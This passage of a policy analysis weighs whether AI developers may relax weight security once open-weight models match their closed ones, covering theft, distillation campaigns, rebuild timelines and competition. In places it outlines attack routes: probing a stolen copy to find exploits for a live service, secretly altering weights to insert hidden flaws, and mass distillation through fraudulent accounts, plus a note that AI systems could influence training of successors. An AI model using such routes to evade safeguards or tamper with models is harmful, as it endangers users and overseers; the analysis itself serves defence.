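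A developer could address both the EU exemption and the state laws in a single document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU code and SB 53. If a developer used such a framework and claimed the EU exemption for an unreleased model, it would probably have to disclose the weaker protection under California law, at least in outline.

### Export controls and leaked secrets

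American law dealt with similar problems long before the theft of language models was a concern. Under the general export regulations, the government can lift a control on an item if buyers can get one of comparable quality from foreign suppliers in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. This condition is called foreign availability. When it holds, the control does not keep the item from an adversary, and American companies lose sales to foreign competitors.

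The first of these reasons also applies to model weights. One downloadable file can supply everyone, so the only question is whether the quality is comparable. The second reason mostly doesn't apply, because a developer that guards its weights can still sell access to the model.

The export regulations also generally do not cover published technology. This rule partly protects free speech and open research, and it exempts only the published material itself, not a company's unpublished designs for a similar machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore needed a separate exclusion for closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, and its reasoning for that exclusion is much closer to the reasoning behind foreign availability.

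The rule for US government secrets is the opposite. Under section 1.1(c) of Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, classified information is not automatically declassified when someone leaks identical or similar information. One common reason is that a leak may be incomplete or false, and declassifying the information would confirm it. Another is that anyone with access could otherwise declassify a document by leaking it.

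Confirmation from the developer matters little for model weights, because someone who downloads a model can run it and see what it does. The worry about incentives applies more to weights, and is much the same as the incentive argument for a fixed baseline.

The most useful part of the order is the word "automatically", which means that a leak alone does not declassify information. Officials may still declassify it, and must do so once it no longer meets the standard for secrecy, but they have to review it first. Under the EU code, by contrast, a developer can treat its duties as over on the day a better open-weight model appears. A rule for weights could instead require a review when that model is released, and keep the existing protection in force until the developer has shown that the closed model offers a thief nothing important that the public one lacks. The order also refers to "similar"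 information, which supports the same caution because two documents on the same subject may differ in the one detail that an adversary needs.

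## What a stolen model gives beyond the public level

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets everything the model can do, and some advantages that capability tests don't measure. This counts against Premise 3 of the argument for relaxing security, which is that stealing a closed model adds little harm once attackers can download an open-weight model with the same dangerous capability.

### One file, every capability

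A closed model's excess capability is what it can do that no open-weight model can. The model's hacking skill and its knowledge of biology are in the same file, so a developer can't protect one more strongly than the other. The whole file therefore needs at least as much protection as the most dangerous part of the excess requires.

A single model's capabilities can call for very different levels of security. For models that could help with known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of third-party applications and software updates. For models that could help with novel weapons, it recommends roughly SL4. A model that could help with both needs SL4, even if an open-weight model matches it on known weapons but not on novel ones.

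The example below uses invented levels for three capabilities. In both cases, open-weight models match the closed model on two of the three.

| Capability | Level it calls for | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | SL4 | Matched | Not matched |
| Cyberattacks | SL3 | Not matched | Matched |
| Large-scale fraud | SL2 | Matched | Matched |
| **Level the file needs** | | **SL3** | **SL4** |

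In case A, the developer can go down from SL4 to SL3, but no further. That reduction might save it a lot. In case B, the two matched capabilities save it nothing. A rule that counted matched capabilities or averaged test scores would treat the two cases the same.

The file may need more security than this method suggests, because small leads over open-weight models add up across domains. Suppose again that extra security reduces the probability of theft by 0.08 and costs 3 units, and that the closed model would enable 15 more units of harm than open-weight models in each of three domains. The extra security would prevent an expected 0.08 × 15 = 1.2 units of harm in each domain, which is less than its cost, but 0.08 × 45 = 3.6 units across all three, which is more.

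A developer could try to avoid the problem by making a second version of the model without the dangerous skill and guarding that version less. The skill would have to be missing from the weights, because a thief can undo training that only makes the model refuse requests. Moonshot attempted this by removing cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Leaving out the relevant data may not be enough either. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes internal research finding that training a model on a more advanced model's outputs could help it gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the outputs contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task. If that's right, a developer has to test the second version on the dangerous task before giving it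 weaker protection.

### Improvement after the theft

A model can also become more dangerous after someone steals it. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who later advocated rewriting Anthropic's safety policy, gave this as one of his reasons for favouring a pause in AI development. He wrote that if stolen weights became widely available, it would be hard to rule out that later enhancements would make the model more dangerous. The enhancements he had in mind were better methods and data for further training, new software tools, and better prompting, such as getting the model to reason step by step.

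The first version of Anthropic's policy made some allowance for this by counting a model as ASL-3 if further work could give it a dangerous ability for less than 1% of the original training cost. But testers could only try the techniques they knew about, and a thief can keep the weights until better techniques appear.

Useful tools for attackers have spread quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks with little human involvement. By September 2026, it had found every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, working the same way. It reported that publicly available software such as PentAGI reproduces much of what the earlier campaign needed. The attackers in Anthropic's report used Claude through its service, but someone with a stolen model could presumably connect it to the same software.

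Someone with an open-weight model could do the same, which weakens Karnofsky's point when an open equivalent exists. Later tools add to the harm from theft only if they help the stolen model more than the public one. That can depend on the length of the task. In an invented example, the open-weight model gets each step of an attack right 95% of the time and the stolen model 98% of the time. One mistake ruins the attack, and a new tool halves both models' error rates.

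| Attack | Open, no tool | Stolen, no tool | Lead | Open, with tool | Stolen, with tool | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 21% | 55% | 33 points | 47% | 74% | 27 points |
| 100 steps | 0.6% | 13% | 13 points | 8% | 37% | 29 points |

The tool reduces the stolen model's lead on the shorter attack and more than doubles it on the longer one. Before the tool existed, both models usually failed at the longer attack, so a tester comparing them on it might have called them equivalent.

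A thief can gain only a limited amount by keeping a stolen model and improving it later. Many people improve popular open-weight models and share the results, while a thief who keeps the copy private has to do most of the work alone. Newer open-weight models will also appear in the meantime, and some will probably be better than the improved stolen model. The possibility of later improvement is therefore a good reason to require a safety margin before calling two models equivalent, but a weak reason to keep protecting a model long after open-weight models have clearly overtaken it.

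### What else the file gives a thief

A thief may be able to work out the model's architecture from the weights. The training methods are much harder to recover, because the weights don't contain the training data, the code or a record of failed experiments. An equally capable open-weight model may have a different design, so a competitor could still learn something from the closed model's design, particularly if the closed model is cheaper to run. A criminal who only wants to use the model gains little from knowing how it works.

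A copy can also help an attacker find weaknesses in the developer's live service. Repeated attempts to make the model misbehave on the service may get the attacker's account closed. With a private copy, the attacker can try as often as they like without anyone noticing, then try whatever works on the developer's service. An equally capable open-weight model is less useful for this because it will share only some of the closed model's weaknesses. Attacks developed on the stolen copy may still fail, because the service may have separate filters that the thief didn't steal.

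These weaknesses mainly put the service's users at risk. If a company lets a model read its email, for example, someone who knows how to mislead that model might get it to forward confidential messages. The danger depends on how many people use the model and what they let it do. It would mostly disappear once the developer retired the model, unless a newer model had the same weaknesses.

Finally, a thief could make money by selling access to the model without having paid to develop it. Developers already complain that competitors benefit from their investment by training on their models' outputs. Anthropic told two US senators in a June 2026 letter that such copying turned hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a subsidy for the country's rivals, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.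 The article also cites a Bloomberg report that US officials put the cost to American developers in the billions of dollars.

Only some of these losses justify a security requirement. A developer already has a reason to protect its revenue, but it doesn't suffer most of the harm from an attack on other people, so it may spend too little on preventing one.

| What theft gives | Who mainly bears the loss | Does an open equivalent remove the problem? |
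|---|---|---|
| Excess dangerous capability | The public | Yes, if it matches every dangerous capability in the file |
| Later improvement | The public | Mostly, if the open model improves as much |
| Design and training methods | The developer | Only if the open model has a similar design |
| Weaknesses in the live service | Users and people affected by their systems | Mostly not |
| Commercial value | The developer | Partly, because customers have a free alternative |

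The commercial row affects whether a developer keeps its extra security after a requirement is relaxed. Suppose theft would cost the developer 50 units in lost business. Extra security that reduces the probability of theft by 0.08 is then worth 4 units, so the developer would pay the cost of 3 without any rule. If the open-weight model has already taken many of the customers and theft would cost only 20 units, the security is worth 1.6 and the developer would probably drop it. An open equivalent can therefore weaken the public and private reasons for security at the same time, so commercial interest may not keep the protection in place.

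Design secrets are a less clear case. Their theft mainly harms the company that owns them, but if they helped a careless developer build more dangerous models, the public would be harmed too.

### Secret tampering

An attacker with access to the weights might alter them instead of copying them. Suppose someone changes a model that thousands of companies use to write software, so that it inserts a hidden flaw whenever it writes code for a particular bank. The free availability of a similar model does not make the bank any safer. The harm depends on how much people rely on the altered model, and a model can have millions of users even if it is worse than the best open-weight model in every respect.

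The benefit of protecting against tampering therefore needs its own calculation:

**benefit of tamper protection = reduction in the probability of tampering × harm to those who rely on the altered model**

Unlike the formula for theft, this one subtracts nothing for open-weight models.

Open-weight models show that keeping weights secret and protecting them from tampering are separate tasks. Their publishers make the weights public, but still need to prevent anyone from replacing the official download with an altered version. People who download a model can compare their file with a published digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file does. Customers of a closed model never see the file, so they depend on the developer to make that check.

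Some security controls serve only one of the two purposes, and others serve both.

| Control | Protects secrecy | Protects integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Yes | No |
| Fake weights as bait for thieves | Yes | Hardly |
| Comparing the file in service with the approved version | No | Yes |
| Checking training data for tampering | No | Yes |
| Approval by two people | Yes | Yes, if it covers changes as well as copying |
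| Running only tested and signed code | Yes | Yes |

If theft no longer endangers the public because an equivalent open-weight model exists, a developer can consider dropping the controls that only protect secrecy. The other controls should stay as long as people rely on the model. Keeping them reduces the possible savings, but dropping limits on outgoing data could still help, since some of RAND's experts thought such limits would harm legitimate work.

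Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry cover tampering. Once AI systems can largely automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not greatly increase the risk of a catastrophe, including by modifying models without permission. It says this will probably require restrictions on everyone up to the chief executive. Limits on outgoing data would not stop an executive from secretly changing a model's goals, because doing so does not require moving the file.

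Anthropic's plans for that stage include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders. The search would also cover training that conflicts with the company's public Constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. These measures mainly protect the integrity of the models. Anthropic also notes that AI systems used inside AI companies may be able to influence how developers train and test later models. A tampered model in that position could do damage well beyond its own answers, regardless of which models others had published.

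### Copying a model through its public service

Protecting the weights may achieve little if competitors can copy the model's abilities by training their own models on its public service's answers (distillation). Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says the technique can transfer capabilities from large models to smaller ones "with minimal performance loss". A developer could then pay for SL4 while its rivals took much of the model's value through the service. Limits on outgoing data would not stop them, because the service exists to send out answers.

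Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs. It says they mainly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks. One of the three, MiniMax, allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic has since made further accusations.

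| Date of Anthropic's allegation | Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba (April 22 to June 5) | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba (May to July) | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot (May to July) | Over 23 million |

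The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added. At the average rate Anthropic alleges for May to July, Alibaba would have needed about ten days to collect as many exchanges as the three developers in the February report did in total.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop, the agencies said distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, saying only that it was probably aware of the campaigns.

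The accusations are disputed. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. Alibaba denied wrongdoing in response to the June accusation, and nobody had independently verified Anthropic's claims, according to Kumari's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes an industry researcher who calls distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Distillation is common, as Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts.

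Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and uses them to argue for export controls. Its figures, even if accurate, count requests, which are a poor measure of how much ability the other developers gained. White House official Michael Kratsios said in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). But a model can appear to match another on public tests and still be less useful to an attacker.

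Distillation seems to copy general skills well. Anthropic says its research found large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. Another AI developer could therefore use distillation to get much of what it would gain by stealing the weights.

For most other attackers, distillation is a much poorer substitute for stealing the weights. A distiller needs engineers, a lot of computing power and a model of its own to train, and Anthropic says that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. A criminal gang that stole the weights would need only enough hardware to run them. Without the weights, it would probably have to wait for a distiller to publish a model. That model would then count as an open-weight alternative under premise 2, so distillation should not count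 again as a separate reason to relax security.

Distillation is also slower than theft, and the developer can interrupt it by closing accounts. The American agencies suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, although The Next Web warns that ordinary customers could get worse answers by mistake. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the US government's plan will worry Chinese developers much. Still, a thief with the weights faces none of these obstacles and could use the stolen model to train others with no limit on requests.

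Distillation does not seem to copy everything. If it did, open-weight models would presumably catch up almost as soon as a new closed model was released. Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models behind the American frontier at about seven months since 2023, including nearly two years of alleged distillation. The lag might well have been longer without distillation. Just Security also cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get close to the frontier with far less computing power.

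The remaining gaps may be largest in dangerous skills. According to the joint advisory, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. Yet its GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 only on science and mathematics and fell short at turning browser flaws into attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also trailed the leading closed models at such attacks. This pattern would make sense if distillation transferred general reasoning better than skills that closed services try to block. But how much each model learned from Claude or GPT isn't public, so the evidence is only suggestive.

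Distillation also can't copy a model that the distiller can't use. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public. It now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. If developers restrict more of their strongest models in this way, distillers will be able to copy less through public services, and stolen weights will give an attacker more capabilities that aren't available elsewhere.

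## Security as preparation for later models

The formula for the benefit of extra security covers one model with its current abilities. But the networks, buildings and vetted staff that protect a developer's current model will also protect its next one, which may be able to do things that no open-weight model can. A developer that takes this into account would judge its security by all the models it expects to protect, including future ones.

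How much this preparation matters depends on how long strong security takes to build. A developer that could restore every control in a week could relax security when an open-weight model caught up and tighten it again before finishing its next model. But if restoring the controls takes years, relaxing them now leaves the next model exposed to theft.

The developer also needs the protection before it knows how dangerous the new model is. Weights exist throughout training, so a thief can copy an unfinished, untested model. RAND raises the possibility of applying security measures by default to potentially risky models until someone has assessed them.

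### How long high security takes to build

In 2024 RAND listed eight measures it considered urgent, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access and starting an insider-threat programme. It thought developers who prioritised these measures could achieve most of them within about a year. Most of the eight belong to SL3 or below. RAND estimated that defences against the most capable states would take roughly five years.

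Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections 20 months after it published the first version of its policy. That may overstate the time needed to prepare the security measures, since the company activated the protections when it had a model that warranted them, and they also included measures against misuse of its public service. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a strong majority of a further list of security improvements by July 2027.

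The task force behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues wants developers to be able to activate SL5, the highest security level, within six months of deciding to. This assumes they have already finished the preparations that take longer, which the task force hopes they will do by 2028 or 2029.

| Goal | Estimated or actual time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most of eight urgent measures | About a year | RAND |
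| ASL-3 | 20 months from first policy to activation | Anthropic |
| Further hardening of one company's systems | Mostly complete by July 2027 | Anthropic |
| Defences against the most capable states | Perhaps five years | RAND |
| SL5 as an option | 2028 or 2029, then six months to activate | Thiergart and colleagues |

There seems to be no published estimate for SL4 alone, although that is roughly the level Anthropic recommends for the whole industry once AI systems can automate AI research. The company considers it plausible that its own systems will be able to do so as soon as early 2027. If so, that capability may arrive before the recommended security is in place, and a developer that had let its existing security lapse would start even further behind.

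### Why developers can't hurry it

Chip makers have to build some of the protection into the chips. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can refuse the host computer access to their memory and that encrypt the data they send each other. Developers have to request these features while the maker is still planning the chip, because nobody can add them after manufacture. A developer that stops asking when an open-weight model catches up may find the features missing from the chips it buys years later.

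Buildings pose a similar problem. The draft standard calls for rooms with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and for shielding against electromagnetic signals that could reveal data. Builders should install the shielding during construction as far as practicable, and security should influence the choice of site. A developer can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre into a shielded one, but a shielded building that is half empty at first will still be available later.

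Vetting staff also takes time, and the checks expire. The draft has five tiers of trust, and companies would rescreen people in the top tier every 13 months. Only these people could enter the protected zones without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. A developer that stopped rescreening for more than 13 months would have no top-tier staff with a current check. Vetting could take longer if companies also need government help. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the White House coordinate the government's work on AI security over two to three years.

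Researchers would also have to change how they work. Because the draft's weight enclaves run only tested and signed code, nobody may write and run code interactively inside them. Experiments could run under looser rules elsewhere on the isolated network. Staff would need time to develop tools and routines for this. They would probably lose the habit if the developer returned to ordinary practices for a year or two.

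Finally, restoring a control doesn't remove an attacker who got in while it was off. RAND cites its own 2017 study, which found a median of five years between an exploit developer finding an unknown software flaw and an outsider detecting it. That figure measures how long flaws go undetected, and there seems to be no public figure for how long intruders stay inside AI developers' systems. But a state agency that entered through such a flaw during a relaxed period might still be there after the developer tightened its security. The developer would have to search its devices, and perhaps replace equipment it had bought without proper checks, before trusting the network with a more dangerous model.

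### Progress on "moonshot" security research

Anthropic's "moonshot" projects, which explore ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers, provide some of the best public evidence of what top-level security would require of a working AI company. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of Anthropic's roadmap, lists the early candidates, which included a pilot programme for vetting staff and a system in which even the company's own researchers would never handle raw weights. The company chose two projects in April 2026.

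One was a small mock-up of its main research work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical controls. The company planned to list the necessary components and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by May 15. In early May it moved the deadline to September 30 so that it could use the resources to harden its systems in more immediate ways. It also said that, after its first discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

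In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the project. It had run workloads in prototype environments to test how much these would reduce productivity, and had begun implementing the controls on its list. But it had not focused on physical security, and it published no figures for costs, lost productivity or timelines. It plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

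The other project produced a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all model traffic on its internal systems, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. These checks protect against tampering more than theft.

The company went from a list of ideas to a partial prototype in eight months. That is quick for research, but physical security, the slowest part, is still mostly undone.

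### A gap after the next threshold

Suppose a developer needs 18 months to rebuild its strongest protections and releases a more capable model every six months. Both figures are assumptions, though 18 months is close to the time between Anthropic's first policy and its adoption of ASL-3.

At month 0, an open-weight model matches the developer's best model, and the developer dismantles its protections. At month 6, the developer realises that its model due at month 12 will probably cross a higher threshold, so it starts rebuilding them. The protections are ready at month 24. From month 12 to month 24, the developer has models that no open-weight model matches, and its security is too weak under its own policy. It could avoid this by delaying the new model for a year, but that would probably cost far more than keeping the protections would have.

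The length of the gap follows from a simple subtraction:

**months without protection = months needed to rebuild − months of warning before the threshold**

If the warning is longer than the rebuilding time, there is no gap. The table assumes six months of warning and a new model every six months, starting with the one that crosses the threshold. The one-month figure is a guess.

| Time to rebuild | What might take this long | Months without protection | New models exposed |
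|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Rules on who approves access | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | Activating SL5 after finishing the slow work | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | Most of RAND's urgent measures | 6 | 1 |
| 18 months | The developer in the example | 12 | 2 |
| 60 months | Defences against the most capable states | 54 | 9 |

The six-month row suggests a compromise. A developer could keep its shielded buildings, suitable chips and up-to-date vetting, switch off the controls that burden daily work, and turn them back on when it expected to need them. It could safely drop any control it could restore within the warning time. It should leave a margin, though, because a model may be more capable than its developer predicted.

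Leading developers usually have a newer model to protect, so they are more likely to face this choice if their progress stalls or if an open-weight developer matches their newest model unusually fast.

### Which controls can change for one model

A developer can still treat an old model differently from a new one when only the old one has an open-weight equivalent. How much their security can differ depends on whether the controls apply to individual models or to the whole company.

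| Control | Can the developer relax it for the old model alone? |
|---|---|
| Storage on the best-protected servers | Yes, by moving the model |
| Limits on which companies may host the model | Yes |
| Tracking of copies and approval for access | Yes |
| Limits on outgoing data | Yes, if the model moves outside the restricted network |
| Staff vetting | Only for people with no access to newer models |
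| Login and identity systems | No |
| Isolated networks, shielded buildings and secure chips | No, though newer models can use the freed space |
| Security team and simulated attacks | Mostly not |

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues already allows this kind of division. Each company designates the models that need SL5 protection, and only systems with direct access to those models have to be inside weight enclaves. A company could take an old model off its list and move it out of the enclave without otherwise changing the enclave. The model could even stay in the same building, in an area the draft calls a Black Zone, which has no network connection to protected information.

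The old model's systems have to be thoroughly separated from the new model's. In 2022 an attacker tricked their way into Uber's systems. According to RAND, the attacker then used the stolen login details to reach a security tool and run code on other machines. If the same staff accounts worked on both models' servers, an attacker who broke into a lightly guarded old server could reach the new one in a similar way.

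Shared controls also protect research for later models. An open model that matches an old one doesn't make that research public, and the research can be very valuable. According to a later RAND report on research know-how, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

A developer's models share most of the expensive controls, so relaxing security for one old model will usually save little. The larger gain may be commercial, because with looser hosting rules the developer could offer the old model through more cloud companies or let customers run it on their own machines.

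### When preparation isn't worth the cost

Preparing for later models justifies keeping strong security only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Without that test, preparation could justify any expense, because there is always a next model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that theft of the next model would add 100 units of harm and strong security reduces the probability of theft by 0.08. A gap in protection would then add 8 units of expected harm. Keeping the security until the next threshold costs the equivalent of 3 units. Leaving aside the cost of rebuilding, preparation is worth it if the chance of crossing the threshold before the developer could rebuild is above 3/8, or 37.5%. The developer should keep the security if that chance is 60%, which makes the expected benefit 4.8 units, and drop it if the chance is 10%, which makes the benefit 0.8.

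If the developer could restore a control in time, dropping it leaves no gap, and the only reason to keep it is to avoid the expense of setting it up again. The preparation argument is therefore strong for controls that are slow to restore when the developer is likely to reach a threshold soon, and weak otherwise. To apply it, a developer or regulator would need to know how much money and research time each control uses per year, and how much money and time it would take to restore. Anthropic's mock-up may have produced some of these figures for the highest levels, and publishing them would help settle the matter.

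Demanding too much preparation could also backfire. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic defended the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy partly by arguing that very costly safeguards at higher thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached them. A rule that required even more expensive safeguards at each threshold would strengthen that incentive.

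The preparation argument also doesn't apply to a company that will only sell or adapt an existing model, because it has no stronger model to prepare for. Its plans need checking, however, and its chip orders, hiring and training budget are better evidence than a public statement. Further training or new tools could also push its existing model over a threshold. If the company might return to the frontier, relaxing security saves money only if the total savings while it is away exceed the cost of rebuilding it. For example, a company that saved 3 units a year and later paid 12 to rebuild (the figures are invented) would save money overall only if it stayed away for more than four years.

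A cloud company, however, may also hold another developer's newest model on its shared systems, even if it trains no models itself.

A stronger objection is that security specialists are scarce, and time they spend guarding a matched model may be time they don't spend on the newest one. Anthropic made a similar trade-off between long-term research and immediate hardening when it postponed its mock-up in May 2026. But the old model adds little work if it shares protected systems with the new one. Most of the extra work comes from separate copies, since staff have to track each one, review who can access it and respond to alerts. Deleting copies that nobody needs would reduce that work without weakening any protection.

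Relaxing security for old models helps protect the newest one only if the developer reassigns the freed staff instead of cutting its security budget. RAND generally advises developers to finish one security level before investing in the next, but says that those needing several levels within a few years may have to start on the slowest measures in parallel. Freed staff could therefore work on vetting, secure buildings and requirements for future chips.

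A breakdown of security staff's hours by model would show how much time relaxing protection for matched models could free. If those models take up a fifth of the hours, relaxing their protection could noticeably improve the security of the newest model. If they take up 2%, separating the systems might take more time than it frees.

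## Effects on competition between developers and between states

The formula for the benefit of extra security includes the harm that thieves do by misusing a model. Theft also changes which developers and states are ahead, which affects how carefully each can work without falling behind.

### How theft changes a race

A rival that steals a model saves the money and months needed to train it. The developer still has the model but loses some of its lead. That matters for safety, because a developer with a lead can stop to test or fix a dangerous model without being overtaken.

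Anthropic's policy promises to delay a model that could automate AI research, but only while the company believes it has a significant lead. If a competitor stole that model, the promise would probably lapse.

A developer that expects its model to be stolen has more reason to release it early and earn what it can, instead of taking time to make it safer. Suppose the safety work on a finished model would take three months, and a rival has a 10% chance of copying the model each month. The rival then has a 27% chance of getting the model before the work is done, and its copy will lack the improvements made after the theft. If the monthly chance is 1%, the chance over the three months is about 3%.

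Jordan's doubt about securing AI labs is that if anyone could steal any model, few would pay to train one, and the race would slow down. But this would happen only if theft were easy enough to destroy a model's commercial value. If only a few intelligence agencies can steal weights, developers can still sell access to millions of customers, so they keep racing, and the theft erases the lead that would have let them slow down.

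How much lead a theft removes depends on what the rival could already use:

**months of lead lost = months the rival's best available model is behind − months the stolen model is behind**

Both lags are measured from the developer's newest model, and the figures below are invented.

| Best model the rival can already use | Stolen model | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, 8 months behind | The newest | 8 months |
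| An open-weight model, 5 months behind | The newest | 5 months |
| An open-weight model, 5 months behind | 3 months behind | 2 months |
| An open-weight model, 5 months behind | 5 months behind | None |

In the last row, the stolen model is only as good as the public one, so the developer loses no lead. The rival saves no training costs either, because it could have downloaded an equally good model for free. It might still learn something from the stolen model's design.

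### States and small groups

In an essay that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, Dario Amodei says his main concern is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress people. His second concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems.

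An equally good open-weight model removes most of what either a state or a small group would gain from theft. If the public model is slightly worse, a state with large data centres could still benefit from running many copies of a stolen model for weapons research, surveillance or AI development, and even a two-month lead could be valuable. A criminal gang doesn't need a lead over rivals, so it gains only if the stolen model can complete a step that the public one can't. But a gang could sell the weights to a state, so a developer can't assume that the thief will be the only user.

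Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the US without American chips, and that distillation can bring it within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Theft would get around both limits, because running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one and the copy is as good as the original. If Amodei is right about chips and distillation, a rival state has most reason to steal the newest weights, which are also the least likely to have an open equivalent.

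### The case against one-sided security

Anthropic's collective-action argument is that if only careful companies hold back, the least careful ones set the pace. The same argument can also be made against strict security. If security slows research and only careful developers adopt it, the lead may pass to developers who take fewer precautions of any kind.

Suppose, as an invented example, that extra security cuts the yearly chance of a rival stealing a developer's newest model from 10% to 2%, and that theft would shorten the developer's lead by eight months. The security then saves an average of 0.08 × 8 = 0.64 months of lead a year, or about 5% of a year. If it slows research by more than 5%, the developer loses more lead than the security saves. If an open-weight model is five months behind, theft shortens the lead by only five months, and the break-even slowdown falls to about 3%. If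 the open-weight model is as good as the newest closed one, the break-even slowdown is zero.

The result depends heavily on the probability of theft. If a determined state has a 60% chance of stealing the weights without the extra security and a 20% chance with it, a developer with an eight-month lead could accept a slowdown of about 27%. These calculations count only the lead, and the harm from misuse is a further reason for security, even when it shortens the lead on balance.

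One-sided security is also weak because a thief who wants any leading model can choose the worst-protected one. Suppose two developers have equally good closed models and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights. The chance that at least one model leaks is 19%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2%, the combined chance falls to about 12%, assuming the thieves don't respond. If they turn to the other developer, the combined chance falls by less.

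The best argument against dropping security to keep up with careless developers is that they may also be the ones who benefit from theft. A careful developer that dropped its security could end up giving them its newest model. The cost of security is also a reason to require it of every developer. Anthropic thinks the best way to put its industry recommendations into effect is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers, with countries harmonising their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

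Competition gives a developer little reason to relax security on an old model that open-weight models have matched. Its researchers presumably do most of their work on newer models, so looser rules for the old one would speed them up very little.

### Concentrated power and hidden progress

Strong security also helps a few companies keep powerful models to themselves. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24 and signed by many technology companies, makes a general case against relying on closed models, which it says "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The signatories add that concentrating advanced AI in a few such models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues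 that American regulations penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones and let other countries lead in open models.

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still publish test results, let outsiders test the model and sell access to it. But the strictest security also limits what employees may know, and employees are often the first who could object. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive its unredacted Risk Reports. It now requires that at least 200 employees receive them, because some information may be sensitive enough that fewer people should see it. Everyone else with regular clearance gets a minimally redacted version. If a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must send every part of the report to at least one external reviewer, except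 for anything it withholds for legal reasons.

Secrecy about progress can also make a race worse, since a rival that can't tell how far ahead a developer is may assume the lead is large and hurry. Amodei raises a version of this worry about China, that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the army and the security services.

An equally good open-weight model weakens both the case for securing a model's weights and the objection that securing them concentrates power. A company gains little power over others by locking up a model they can match with a free download. The objection is strongest for the newest models, which are also the ones whose theft would do the most harm.

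### Who gains when someone publishes a strong model

If a developer's obligations depend on the best open-weight model, another company's release can reduce them. Under the EU code, each stronger open-weight model may exempt more closed models from the listed security measures. A developer could try to exploit this by publishing an open-weight model or encouraging others to publish one.

Developers would rarely save enough on security to justify publishing a strong model. Suppose a company has one strong closed model and five weaker ones, and publishing the strong one would save it 3 units on protecting each of the others. The EU wording doesn't prevent a developer from counting its own release, so the company would save 15 units in total. If publishing would lose it 100 units in sales of the strong model, the saving is far too small. If the model is near retirement and would earn only 10,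 the saving could make publishing worthwhile. Even then, the saving would probably be smaller than 15, because the five models share most of their protection with newer ones. Competitors would also benefit from the release without paying for it.

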